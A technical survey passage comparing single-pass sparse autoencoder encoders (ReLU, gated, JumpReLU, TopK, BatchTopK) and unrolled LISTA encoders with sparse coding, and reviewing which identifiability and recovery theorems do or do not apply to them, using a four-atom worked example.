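A negative bias helps only partly. Suppose the unit fires when w·x exceeds a threshold θ, and d1 and d3 can each occur alone at any strength up to 1. The unit stays off in those cases only if w·d1 and w·d3 are both at most θ. Then w·d4 is at most 1.4θ, so the unit misses d4 at any strength below 1/1.4, or about 0.71. Sparse coding with λ = 0.1 detects d4 alone at any strength above 0.1.

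Gregor and LeCun describe the same problem for image filters in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*. When an edge matches one of two filters with similar orientations, the best code uses only that filter, but a single-layer encoder activates both. Vafaii and colleagues, among others, have proved general limits of this kind, which a later section covers.

Training can avoid some of these errors by producing atoms that overlap less. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained several types of sparse autoencoder on images of handwritten digits. The autoencoders with single-pass encoders learned atoms that overlapped less than those learned by one that used matching pursuit, a difference the researchers attribute to one-pass inference. But if the features behind the data do overlap, the learned atoms cannot all match them.

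### Activation functions in sparse autoencoders

Designers of sparse autoencoders have mostly kept the linear map and changed σ. The earliest sparse autoencoders for language models used a ReLU and an L1 penalty. The penalty makes activations systematically too small, just as it biases lasso coefficients toward zero. This effect is called shrinkage.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the encoder must both detect which features are present and estimate how strong they are. Their gated encoder therefore multiplies the outputs of two paths, one that gives zero or one for each unit and another that computes a magnitude. Only detection needs the L1 penalty, so they apply it only to the first path. In their experiments this removed the shrinkage, and in typical settings the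 gated encoder needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. The two paths share their weights up to a scale factor, so each unit still depends on a single projection and is equivalent to a JumpReLU unit.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use the JumpReLU directly, learning a separate threshold for each unit and penalizing the number of active units. They motivate it with a unit whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present. When the feature is absent, the pre-activation is low but sometimes still positive. A ReLU can remove these false positives only with a more negative bias, which also lowers the correct activations. A JumpReLU can remove them without changing the correct activations.

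This works when false pre-activations are smaller than true ones. Overlap between atoms can reverse that order. In the four-atom example, d4 is absent but has a pre-activation of 0.6, while d2 is present and has only 0.3. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.1 outputs (1, 0.3, 0, 0.6), which removes the shrinkage but leaves d4 active.

TopK makes hidden units compete by keeping only the k highest activities in the layer. Makhzani and Frey proposed it in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) as a fast method for problems too large for conventional sparse coding. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). TopK sets the number of active units directly and needs no L1 penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes.

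Whether a TopK unit is active depends on how its pre-activation ranks among all the others, so its output depends on more than one projection. With tied weights and k = 1, TopK correctly identifies d1, d3 or d4 when any one of them occurs alone, at any strength, which no single threshold unit could do for d4. But the ranking only determines which units are selected. A selected unit keeps its whole pre-activation, including any part that another selected unit already accounts for. For the input (1, 0.3, 0), no value of k gives the right support, because d4 always enters before d2. Matching pursuit avoids this because it subtracts d1 before it selects again.

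Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax the fixed limit. They keep the n × k largest activations in a batch of n inputs, so some inputs can have more active units than others. In one model the number ranged from one to more than 80. After training, they replace this selection with a single fixed threshold so that an activation does not depend on the other inputs in the batch. They estimate the threshold from the smallest activations that were kept during selection. The trained encoder is then a JumpReLU encoder, and a unit's activation no longer depends on the activations of other units. In both BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) called the state of the art, each unit in the finished encoder computes its activation from one projection.

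The table compares these encoders on the example, with tied weights, and adds the lasso for reference.

| Method | How it enforces sparsity | What one entry depends on after training | Code for (1, 0.3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, threshold 0.1 | L1 penalty in training | One projection | (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.5) |
| Gated or JumpReLU, threshold 0.1 | L1 penalty on the gate, or penalty on the count, in training | One projection | (1, 0.3, 0, 0.6) |
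| TopK, k = 2 | Limit for each input | One projection and its rank | (1, 0, 0, 0.6) |
| BatchTopK, fixed threshold 0.1 | Limit across each training batch | One projection | (1, 0.3, 0, 0.6) |
| Lasso, λ = 0.1 | L1 penalty for each input | The input and the other coefficients | (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0) |

### The encoder as a projection

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes these encoders in a common framework. Each encoder computes the pre-activations v = Wx + b and then projects v onto a set of allowed codes, meaning that it replaces v with the nearest code in the set. For a ReLU, the set contains all codes without negative entries. TopK also requires that codes have at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a step function, which is itself a projection onto codes made of zeros and ones.

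"Nearest" refers to the distance between the code and the pre-activations, whereas sparse coding measures the distance between the input and its reconstruction. With tied weights and no bias, so that v = Dᵀx, the two distances are related by

‖x − Da‖² = ‖v − a‖² + aᵀ(DᵀD − I)a + constant

where the constant does not depend on the code. For unit-length atoms, the middle term on the right consists of the pairwise overlap terms from the previous section. A code that uses both d1 and d4 incurs an extra cost of 1.2·a₁a₄, for example. The encoder leaves out exactly this term, which is why one pass is enough only when the atoms are orthogonal.

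The choice of set also determines where in input space a unit can be active. For ReLU and JumpReLU units, this region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. For TopK units, it is a union of pyramid-shaped regions. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that ReLU and JumpReLU encoders suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest, while TopK suits concepts that differ in direction and all need the same number of active units. In their experiments, autoencoders missed concepts that violated these assumptions. Two SAEs trained on the same data can detect different features because their encoders allow different regions.

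### Unrolled encoders

An encoder can include some competition and still have a fixed amount of computation. Unrolling means writing a set number of steps of an iterative algorithm as the layers of a network and training the network's weights. Gregor and LeCun introduced the approach in 2010 with learned ISTA, or LISTA. Its first layer computes z₀ = S(Bx), and each later layer computes

zₜ₊₁ = S(Bx + Mzₜ)

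ISTA has the same form, with B = ηDᵀ, M = I − ηDᵀD and a threshold of ηλ. LISTA learns B, M and the thresholds instead of calculating them from the dictionary. With only one layer, LISTA is a single-pass encoder. Each later layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by M, so that active units can suppress or support others, then adds the feedforward drive again and applies the threshold.

The network is also trained differently from a sparse autoencoder. Gregor and LeCun first learned a dictionary by ordinary sparse coding and froze it. They then computed the optimal code for each training input with a slower algorithm and trained the network to predict that code. They tested the network on 10-by-10-pixel image patches, with dictionaries of 100 and 400 atoms, and measured the squared error between the predicted and optimal codes.

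| Encoder | Error, 100 atoms | Error, 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| One step of FISTA, untrained | 21 | 22 |
| Trained single layer | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 further step | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 3 further steps | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| LISTA, 7 further steps | 0.52 | 1.62 |

The untrained step of FISTA, the accelerated version of ISTA, is the tied layer derived above, with signed outputs. Training a single layer removes most of that step's error, though some of the improvement may come only from correcting the scale of a small first step. Adding one step of interaction removes about half of the remaining error. FISTA needed 18 steps to reach the same error with 100 atoms and 35 with 400. LISTA, the trained network, can be so much faster because it only has to work on inputs like those in its training data.

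More accurate codes made less difference to classifying handwritten digits. Gregor and LeCun also unrolled coordinate descent, an algorithm that updates one coefficient at a time, and used its codes for this task. The error was 2.65 percent with the single-layer encoder, 2.32 percent with ten learned steps and 2.15 percent with the optimal codes.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites this work as a sign that the usual SAE encoder is too simple to learn sparse-coding solutions. The errors in the table support that for a frozen dictionary, but they do not measure the error of a sparse autoencoder, whose decoder trains together with the encoder and can adapt to it. A later section reports results from subsequent work that trained multi-step encoders together with their dictionaries.

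The feedback through M can also correct TopK's mistake. *Semi-Unified Sparse Dictionary Learning with Learnable Top-K LISTA and FISTA Encoders* (2025) combines the two by keeping the K largest entries after each LISTA-style update. In the four-atom example, with B = Dᵀ, M = I − DᵀD, K = 2 and only positive values allowed, the first update selects d1 and d4, as plain TopK does. The reconstruction is then too large in the first and third dimensions, so the second update replaces d4 with d2. The third update gives (1, 0.3, 0, 0), the code that generated the input.

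LISTA lies between the two procedures. Its units compete, but it computes the code for a new input without evaluating the sparse-coding objective, and Gregor and LeCun warn that running it for more steps than in training may not bring the code closer to the optimum. LISTA resembles an ordinary deep network because both alternate linear maps with thresholds, but it also adds the original input at every layer and is trained to reproduce optimal codes. A plain feedforward network trained on a task does neither, so the resemblance alone is not evidence that its hidden layers carry out sparse inference.

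## What the sparse-coding guarantees say, and which procedure they cover

In the four-atom example, sparse inference found the right atoms for d1 + 0.3·d2 but not for d1 + d3. Mathematicians have worked out conditions that separate such cases. Some of their theorems assume the dictionary is known and give conditions under which an input determines its code. Others give conditions under which a collection of inputs determines the dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* calls these code-level identifiability and dictionary identifiability, respectively.

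The theorems also differ in what they describe. One may show that only one sufficiently sparse code exists, which is a property of the problem. Another may show that this code is the optimum of some objective, or that a particular algorithm reaches it. Proving one of these does not prove the others.

### When a known dictionary determines the code

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Suppose two different codes, a and a′, reconstruct the same input exactly. Then D(a − a′) = 0, so the atoms with non-zero entries in a − a′ are linearly dependent, and there must be at least spark(D) of them. But a − a′ cannot have more non-zero entries than the two codes have together. If one code has fewer than half the spark, the other must have more than half. A code with k non-zero entries is therefore the unique sparsest code for its input whenever

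k < spark(D)/2

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review this result and others that Donoho and Elad published in 2003. In m dimensions the spark is at most m + 1, and a dictionary of random Gaussian atoms has that spark with probability one. But computing the spark of a given dictionary is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code.

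The coherence μ is much easier to compute, because it needs only the dot products between pairs of atoms. The spark is always at least 1 + 1/μ, which gives a weaker condition that anyone can check:

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

With μ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 5.5, so any code with up to 5 non-zeros is unique. In the four-atom example, μ is 0.8, the overlap between d3 and d4, and the right-hand side is 1.125, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single non-zero. The spark gives the same limit. It is 3, because d4 is a combination of d1 and d3, so a code is guaranteed to be unique only if it has fewer than 1.5 non-zeros.

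Yet the input d1 + 0.3·d2 has a unique two-atom code, because only d2 can account for the second dimension and d1 is the only single atom that accounts for the rest. The input d1 + d3 does not, because 0.25·d1 + 1.25·d4 is another two-atom code for it. Both conditions have to hold for every support of a given size, so one pair of atoms that fails them rules out the guarantee at k = 2 for the whole dictionary. The conditions are sufficient for a particular code to be unique, but not necessary.

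Coherence also becomes a poor guide in large dictionaries. With n atoms in m dimensions, μ is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a language model's layers, this bound is about 0.0156. The coherence condition can then cover at most 32 non-zeros for any arrangement of the atoms, whereas the largest possible spark would allow 2,048.

### When an algorithm finds that code

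Knowing that a code is unique does not provide a way to find it. Basis pursuit selects, among all the codes that reconstruct the input exactly, the one with the smallest L1 sum. The lasso approaches it as λ goes to zero. Orthogonal matching pursuit is the greedy alternative described earlier. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, proved that one condition is enough for both. Let S be the support of the code and D_S the matrix of its atoms. The condition is

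‖D_S⁺d‖₁ < 1 for every atom d outside S

where D_S⁺d contains the weights with which the atoms in S best approximate d. If the absolute values of these weights add up to less than one for every outside atom, both methods recover any code with that support. Statisticians know the condition as irrepresentability, and Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, describe it as a key to controlling the support of lasso solutions.

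In the four-atom example, the best approximation of d4 by d1 and d2 is 0.6·d1, so the sum is 0.6. For d3, the sum is zero. The support {d1, d2} therefore meets the condition, which explains why inference succeeded there. For the support {d1, d3}, d4 is exactly 0.6·d1 + 0.8·d3, so the sum is 1.4 and the condition fails. Of the six possible pairs, only the three that include d2 meet the condition.

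Checking this condition requires knowing the support in advance, but Tropp showed that it holds for every support of size k if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, the same bound as for uniqueness. Bruckstein and colleagues prove the result for orthogonal matching pursuit by analyzing one selection. If the largest coefficient is A, its atom's dot product with the input is at least A(1 − μ(k − 1)), because the other k − 1 atoms in the code can reduce it by at most μ(k − 1)A. An atom outside the code has a dot product of at most Aμk. The algorithm therefore selects an atom in the code if A(1 − μ(k − 1)) > Aμk, which rearranges to the bound. The residual is again a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument repeats until the algorithm has found them all.

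Tropp also refined the bound using the cumulative coherence, μ_k, which is the largest total overlap between one atom and k others. Both methods succeed if μ_k is below one half. In one of his examples, a family of decaying sequences, the coherence is 0.2, so the simpler bound guarantees recovery for at most two non-zeros. But μ_k stays below one half however large k is, so both methods recover any finite combination of these atoms.

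### One dictionary, several answers

The two methods share a bound but differ in strength, and both are weaker than uniqueness. A small constructed dictionary shows these differences. Its 101 atoms in 100 dimensions are the 100 standard basis vectors and one dense atom whose entries are all 0.1. Its coherence is exactly 0.1.

| Property | Largest k for which it holds for every code |
|---|---|
| The coherence condition applies | 5 |
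| Orthogonal matching pursuit finds the code in k steps | 9 |
| Basis pursuit finds the code | 45 |
| The code is the unique sparsest one | 50 |
| The k largest dot products with the input belong to the right atoms | 1 |

Forming the dense atom takes all 100 basis vectors, so the spark is 101 and codes with up to 50 non-zeros are unique. If the input is the sum of eleven basis vectors, its dot product is 1.1 with the dense atom and 1 with each true atom, so orthogonal matching pursuit selects the dense atom first. Basis pursuit avoids this error here, because using the dense atom would require small corrections in the other 89 dimensions.

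The last row concerns a single-pass encoder with tied weights and a TopK non-linearity. An input made of two basis vectors with weights 1 and 0.05 has a unique code, and both algorithms find it. The input's dot products are 1 and 0.05 with the true atoms and 0.105 with the dense atom, so TopK with k = 2 keeps the dense atom and drops the second true one. This is the same kind of error as in the four-atom example. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids it because it subtracts the first atom before choosing the second. The residual's dot product is then 0.005 with the dense atom and 0.05 with the second true atom.

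Uniqueness is thus a property of the equation x = Da and does not constrain the function an encoder computes. Training could give this encoder better weights, but the guarantee for the code would not contribute to that improvement.

### The restricted isometry property

The number of dimensions that recovery needs is much smaller than coherence suggests when the atoms are random. The relevant condition is the restricted isometry property. A dictionary has it at order s, with constant δ, if

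(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Da‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖²

for every code with at most s non-zeros. The dictionary then roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. The difference between two codes with k non-zeros each has at most 2k, so if the property holds at order 2k with δ below one, two such codes cannot produce the same input. With a small enough δ, basis pursuit finds the code too.

Random Gaussian dictionaries have this property with high probability once the number of dimensions reaches C·k·log(n/k), for some constant C. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* works through an example with a million possible features, of which 100 are active. Non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions, while linear recovery, with some error allowed, needs about 20,000. Both figures are calculated with the unknown constants set to one, so only the contrast is informative. Neither figure applies to an SAE encoder, which is non-linear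 but does not run a recovery algorithm.

Learned dictionaries are not random, and checking the property directly requires testing every possible support. Nelson and colleagues therefore test an approximate version of it, and only on combinations of supports that occur in the data.

### When the data determine the dictionary

If the dictionary is unknown, the data can't determine the order, sign or scale of its atoms, because changing the coefficients can offset a change in any of these. Dictionary identifiability therefore means recovering the atoms up to order, sign and scale.

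Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume a true dictionary with a spark above 2k, noiseless inputs with at most k non-zero coefficients each, and enough inputs for every possible support. They conclude that any dictionary that reconstructs all the inputs exactly, with at most k non-zero coefficients for each, is the true dictionary and gives the true codes. The spark condition is assumed only for the true dictionary. One version of the theorem uses k + 1 random inputs for each support, or about 3 × 10²⁴ inputs for 1,000 atoms and k = 10, although Hillar and Sommer note that experiments succeed with fewer than their bounds. They leave open whether any learning algorithm converges to the solution.

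Their paper also shows that recovery differs from interpretability. When an algorithm learned a dictionary from randomly compressed image patches, the atoms looked like noise, but the codes matched those from the full patches, as expected if the algorithm had recovered the true sparse structure.

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gives a guarantee that requires far fewer inputs but covers only square, invertible dictionaries, with n atoms in n dimensions. It assumes that there is no noise and that each coefficient is non-zero at random, independently of the others. On the order of n log n inputs then determine the dictionary and the codes. This is close to the fewest possible, because every atom has to appear at least once.

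Spielman and colleagues also give an algorithm, ER-SpUD, which recovers the rows of the coefficient matrix. Each row holds one atom's coefficients across all inputs. Mixing two rows almost always produces more non-zeros than either has alone, so the true rows are the sparsest linear combinations of the data's rows. ER-SpUD finds them by solving a series of L1 problems. It provably succeeds with up to about √n non-zeros per input, given on the order of n² log² n inputs.

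These results require a square dictionary, so they do not cover superposition. Nelson and colleagues nonetheless cite them, in a paper about overcomplete dictionaries, to support the general statement that dictionary-learning solutions are often identifiable.

Olshausen and Field's approach of minimizing an objective over both dictionary and codes is harder to analyze, because the joint problem is not convex. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, showed that for a sufficiently incoherent basis, again a square dictionary, the true dictionary and coefficients are a local minimum of an L1 criterion. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach extended this kind of result to overcomplete dictionaries with noise and some outliers. Their objective is the lasso loss from the earlier sections, with the best code for each input:

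F(D) = average over inputs of min over a of [ ½‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁ ]

The guarantees for learning a dictionary assume that supports are drawn uniformly at random, that non-zero coefficients are not too small, and that the cumulative coherence μ_k is at most one quarter. Under these assumptions, the objective F has, with high probability, a local minimum close to the true dictionary. When μ = 0.1, coherence alone guarantees μ_k ≤ 1/4 for at most two non-zero coefficients, compared with the five allowed for recovering codes.

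Their further conditions are even stricter. For a dictionary made of two orthonormal bases, they derive the simple form kμ < 1/406. The coherence of such a dictionary is at least 1/√m, so meeting this condition even for k = 1 takes about 165,000 dimensions. The number of inputs required grows as m·n³. With 512 atoms in 512 dimensions, that is 69 billion inputs if the constant factor is one. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion in their experiment. The theorem is more useful for showing how the requirements scale than for testing a given dictionary.

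The guarantee also does not describe the global minimum, or show that learning from an arbitrary start ends near the right local minimum. Gribonval and colleagues list polynomial-time algorithms by Arora, Agarwal and others that recover incoherent overcomplete dictionaries using a clustering step. As of 2014, nobody had tried these algorithms on practical problems.

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion | What it applies to |
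|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness, in Bruckstein and colleagues | Known dictionary; k < spark/2 or k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 | No other code is as sparse | The problem |
| Basis pursuit, in Tropp | Known dictionary; recovery condition or k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 | The code with the smallest L1 sum is the sparsest | Global optimum of a convex problem |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, in Tropp | Same | k steps find the sparsest code | Named algorithm |
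| Restricted isometry, in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* | Known dictionary that roughly preserves lengths at order 2k | The code is unique; L1 minimization finds it if δ is small | The problem; global optimum |
| Hillar and Sommer | Spark above 2k, no noise, inputs for every support | Any exact coding with k non-zeros is the true one | The problem |
| Uniqueness, in Spielman and colleagues | Square dictionary, random sparse coefficients, no noise | The sparsest factorization is the true one | The problem |
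| ER-SpUD, in Spielman and colleagues | Same, with about √n non-zeros at most | The algorithm recovers dictionary and codes | Named algorithm |
| Gribonval and Schnass | Incoherent basis, random sparse coefficients, no noise | The true pair is a local minimum | Local optimum of an L1 criterion |
| Gribonval and colleagues | Incoherent, possibly overcomplete dictionary; limited noise | A local minimum lies near the true dictionary | Local optimum, with the best code for each input |

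No entry in the last column is a single-pass encoder.

### From the theorems to SAE features

A common argument for trusting SAE features is that dictionary learning is identifiable and an SAE learns a dictionary, so its features are the true ones. The argument depends on several premises about the data and the training.

The data must be sparse in the true dictionary. Most of the theorems assume inputs that are exact sums of k atoms, and Tropp points out that when k is smaller than m, such inputs form a set of measure zero. A network's activations can at best lie near them. Weaker guarantees cover nearby inputs. For example, if k is at most 1/(3μ), the error of orthogonal matching pursuit is at most √(1 + 6k) times that of the best code with k atoms. With μ = 0.1 and k = 3, this factor is 4.4. This result bounds the reconstruction error but does not ensure that the algorithm selected the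 right atoms.

The guarantees assume that the true dictionary is incoherent, but nobody can inspect that dictionary. Nelson and colleagues note that the dictionaries SAEs learn often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, because activations cannot be negative. Such a pair brings the coherence close to one, and the guarantee then covers at most one non-zero coefficient. Merging each pair into one signed atom would remove this problem. Even low coherence in the learned dictionary would not show that the true one is incoherent, because it may come from the encoder, as Costa, Fel and colleagues concluded from their experiment on handwritten digits.

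The supports must vary enough to separate the atoms. If d1 and d3 only ever occurred together, with weights in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8, every input containing them would contain a multiple of d4, and it would be impossible to tell from any amount of data that two atoms were involved. A sparsity penalty would favor d4, which needs one coefficient instead of two. Hillar and Sommer have a stricter requirement than Nelson and colleagues, who require only that each atom sometimes be the only one that two inputs share. Concepts that always appear together in text would violate even this milder requirement.

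Training must also reach the right optimum. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the SAE's reconstruction loss when features are so sparse that they almost always occur one at a time. The loss is approximately zero whenever the network reproduces each feature's direction, and some networks do this without any unit that corresponds to a true feature. For example, a ReLU autoencoder with two units per dimension, one for each sign, can copy every input exactly while its units follow the layer's own axes. The analysis covers only reconstruction error, and adding an L1 penalty or a tight TopK limit would exclude some of these solutions, including this one.

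Training can also stop short of the optimum. Tang and colleagues give a case with two features and two units, in which one unit responds equally to both features and the other never responds. The decoder reconstructs each feature as half the sum of the two. No small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone can reduce the loss unless it makes the silent unit respond. The features are orthogonal and occur one at a time, so neither overlap nor a lack of sparsity explains the failure.

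The remaining premise is that the codes are exact, and this is where an SAE differs from sparse coding by design. Gribonval and colleagues' F(D) uses the best code for each input. An SAE with an L1 penalty instead minimizes

G(D, e) = average over inputs of [ ½‖x − De(x)‖² + λ‖e(x)‖₁ ]

where e(x) is the encoder's output. For the same dictionary, G can never be lower than F, and the difference between them is the amortization gap measured in the loss. SAE training therefore minimizes F plus the gap. If the gap is larger at the true dictionary than at some other one, the minimum of G can lie elsewhere even when F has its minimum in the right place. A theorem about the minima of F then does not locate the minima of G.

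Having the right dictionary would not guarantee the right codes. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, two continuous encoders can reconstruct the same inputs equally well while activating different features on them. Two SAEs with the same dictionary could therefore identify different features in the same sentence. The dictionary in the proof was constructed for that purpose, so the theorem shows that this can happen but not how often.

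Hillar and Sommer's theorem is an exception because it applies regardless of how the codes were produced. If a TopK autoencoder reconstructed every input exactly with k active units, and the data met the theorem's conditions on the spark and the supports, its features would be the true ones, up to order and scale, and its activations would equal the true coefficients. Trained SAEs leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem as stated does not apply to them. Whether an encoder with a single linear layer could meet the theorem's conditions depends on which functions it can compute.

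## What has been proved about single-pass encoders

Hillar and Sommer's theorem would extend a sparse-coding guarantee to a single-pass autoencoder only if the autoencoder reconstructed every input exactly from k active units. A short matrix-rank argument shows that it cannot do this when the true dictionary is overcomplete and inputs can contain two or more features. Single-pass encoders can still meet weaker requirements, such as reconstructing inputs with small errors or finding the correct codes for most inputs.

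### Exact recovery of every code

O'Neill and colleagues consider codes with N entries, of which at most K are non-zero, where K is at least 2. A dictionary D turns each code a into an input x = Da with M dimensions, where M is less than N. They prove that no encoder of the form ReLU(Wx) can return the right code for every such input.

Their version allows signed codes and requires the encoder to output the absolute values. A ReLU unit without a bias cannot do this even for a single atom, because its weighted sums for an input and for the negative of that input cannot both be positive. The argument is more informative for non-negative codes. Let G = WD, the N-by-N matrix that maps a code to the pre-activations, so that Gᵢⱼ is the response of unit i to atom j at strength one.

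1. Suppose atom j occurs alone with strength one. Unit j must output 1, so Gⱼⱼ = 1. Every other unit i must output zero, so Gᵢⱼ is zero or negative.
2. Suppose atoms i and j occur together, both with strength one. Unit i must still output 1, but its pre-activation is now 1 + Gᵢⱼ. So Gᵢⱼ = 0.
3. Repeating this for every pair makes G the identity matrix, which has rank N.
4. The input has only M dimensions, so the rank of G = WD is at most M. Since M is less than N, this is a contradiction.

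Step 2 rules out the negative responses that the ReLU allows in step 1. Unit i must output 1 both when atom i is alone and when atom j is also present, so Gᵢⱼ must be zero, with or without a bias. Even with a bias, G is still a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, so its rank is still N.

The unit for d4 in the four-atom example is one such case, because it cannot respond to d4 without also responding to d1 or d3. The unit for d2 does not have this problem, because d2 is not a weighted sum of the other atoms. In a typical overcomplete dictionary, every atom is a weighted sum of others, so every unit fails on some input.

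O'Neill and colleagues also assume that the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property and that M is at least K log(N/K). The impossibility proof uses neither assumption. These assumptions ensure that some other method could recover the codes, so the failure comes from the encoder and not from information lost in the projection.

The equalities in the proof constrain only the active units. Active JumpReLU and TopK units also output their pre-activations, so the argument extends to them and rules out the exact TopK autoencoder that Hillar and Sommer's theorem left open.

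The theorem does not bound the size of the error or the share of inputs that have one. It also concerns exact values, whereas interpretability researchers often care more about which features are present. Identifying those is no easier if features can be arbitrarily weak. Unit i must be off when its feature is absent and on as soon as the feature is slightly present, whatever the strength of feature j. When feature i is absent, the unit's pre-activation must therefore equal the threshold for every strength of feature j, which again requires Gᵢⱼ = 0. This argument fails if every feature that is present has some minimum strength.

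### Exact probabilities under noise

If the input contains noise, no method can recover every code exactly, and the best possible answer is the probability that each feature is present. Vafaii and colleagues showed in October 2026 that an encoder unit cannot always compute this probability. In their model, each atom is independently present or absent, all present atoms have strength one, and the input x is their sum plus Gaussian noise with unit variance. If an atom overlaps with another atom without being parallel to it, no weights w, bias b and scalar function f make f(w·x + b) equal to the atom's probability of being present for every input (Proposition 4.1).

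The proof is easiest to follow with two atoms, d₁ and d₂, whose dot product is c. Let aᵢ(x) be the log-odds that atom i would have if the other atom did not exist. This is a linear function of the input whose gradient is dᵢ. Summing over the two possible states of atom 2 gives the true log-odds of atom 1:

a₁(x) + log[ (1 + exp(a₂(x) − c)) / (1 + exp(a₂(x))) ]

The gradient of this expression is

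d₁ + [ s(a₂ − c) − s(a₂) ] d₂

where s is the logistic function, which rises from zero to one. When the input makes it clear whether atom 2 is present, the two values of s are nearly equal and the log-odds change only along d₁. When atom 2 is in doubt and the overlap is positive, the bracket is negative, so evidence for atom 2 counts against atom 1. This is explaining away. The gradient therefore changes direction from one input to another, but a function of a single projection w·x can change only along w. With more atoms, Vafaii and colleagues follow inputs along directions in which most of the other atoms become certain, and reach the same contradiction.

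This result does not require an overcomplete dictionary, since two overlapping atoms in two dimensions are enough. Without noise, a linear encoder could recover every code in that case by giving each unit weights orthogonal to the other atom. Vafaii and colleagues call their proposition a generalization of O'Neill's theorem, but the two results concern different tasks, only one of which involves noise.

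The proposition does not cover TopK encoders, because their ranking step makes each output depend on more than one projection. TopK encoders still do not compute the exact probability. Within any region of inputs where a TopK unit stays selected, its output depends on only one projection, so its gradient always lies along the same line. The gradient of the exact probability, given above, changes direction within every such region.

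A single projection loses more in some cases than in others. Vafaii and colleagues calculate the loss for an example with two possible causes of wetness, rain and a sprinkler, each with a prior probability of 0.1. Rain adds 2 to the wetness of the lawn and 3 to that of the roof, the sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn only, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.05. The table compares two observations, both with a lawn wetness of 2. The neutral roof has a wetness of 1.5, halfway between its expected values with and without rain.

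| Method | Rain, neutral roof | Sprinkler, neutral roof | Rain, wet roof | Sprinkler, wet roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Their iterative method, converged | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Best single-projection encoder | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

The single-projection encoder lowers the sprinkler's probability when the roof is wet, because its sprinkler unit gives the roof a negative weight. But that weight is the same for every input, so the probability falls from 0.14 to 0.06, while the exact probability falls from 0.29 to 0.03. The iterative method is also inexact, because it treats the two causes as independent given the input. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact distribution, a standard measure of mismatch, averages 0.0085 over inputs, compared with 0.0216 for the encoder.

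A further proposition shows that, if the overlaps are weak enough relative to the noise, the iterative method has a strictly lower average divergence than any single-projection encoder once it has run for long enough. When all atoms have the same length, it is sufficient for that length to be below two standard deviations of the noise. With stronger features, which stand out clearly from the noise, the iterative method can settle in one of several local optima, and the proposition no longer applies.

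### Small errors in every code

The rank argument changes if the encoder is allowed to make small errors. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often merge. Linear representation means that a layer's activations are a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a fixed vector, called a probe, whose dot product with the activations gives the feature's value to within an error ε. They ask how many dimensions, d, a layer needs for linear accessibility when there are m features with values between −1 and 1, at most k of them non-zero.

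If no error is allowed, the matrix of responses G must be the identity, so d must be at least m. If some error is allowed, G only has to be close to the identity, and such a matrix can have a much lower rank. If each atom serves as its own probe and all overlaps between atoms are below ε/k, the other active atoms change any reading by less than ε in total. Random directions have overlaps this small once d is on the order of k² log m / ε², so the number of features m can grow exponentially with d.

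Garg and colleagues also prove that d must be at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k). This lower bound comes from particular bad combinations of features. If d is smaller, any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one disturbs the reading of the other by more than ε/k. By a counting argument, there is then a single feature whose reading at least 2k others disturb by that much. At least k of these push the reading in the same direction, so an input that contains exactly k of those features produces an error greater than ε.

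Adding a bias and an increasing activation function, such as a ReLU, does not improve the scaling, because checking whether ReLU(w·x + b) is positive still amounts to applying a threshold to one weighted sum. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for this task when features are either present or absent. Basis pursuit, by contrast, recovers every code once d is on the order of k log(m/k), which grows roughly in proportion to k rather than k².

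The figures of 920 and 20,000 dimensions from *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, mentioned in the previous section, come from these formulas. With m = 1,000,000 and k = 100,

k·ln(m/k) = 100 × 9.21 ≈ 920

(k²/ln k)·ln(m/k) = (10,000/4.61) × 9.21 ≈ 20,000

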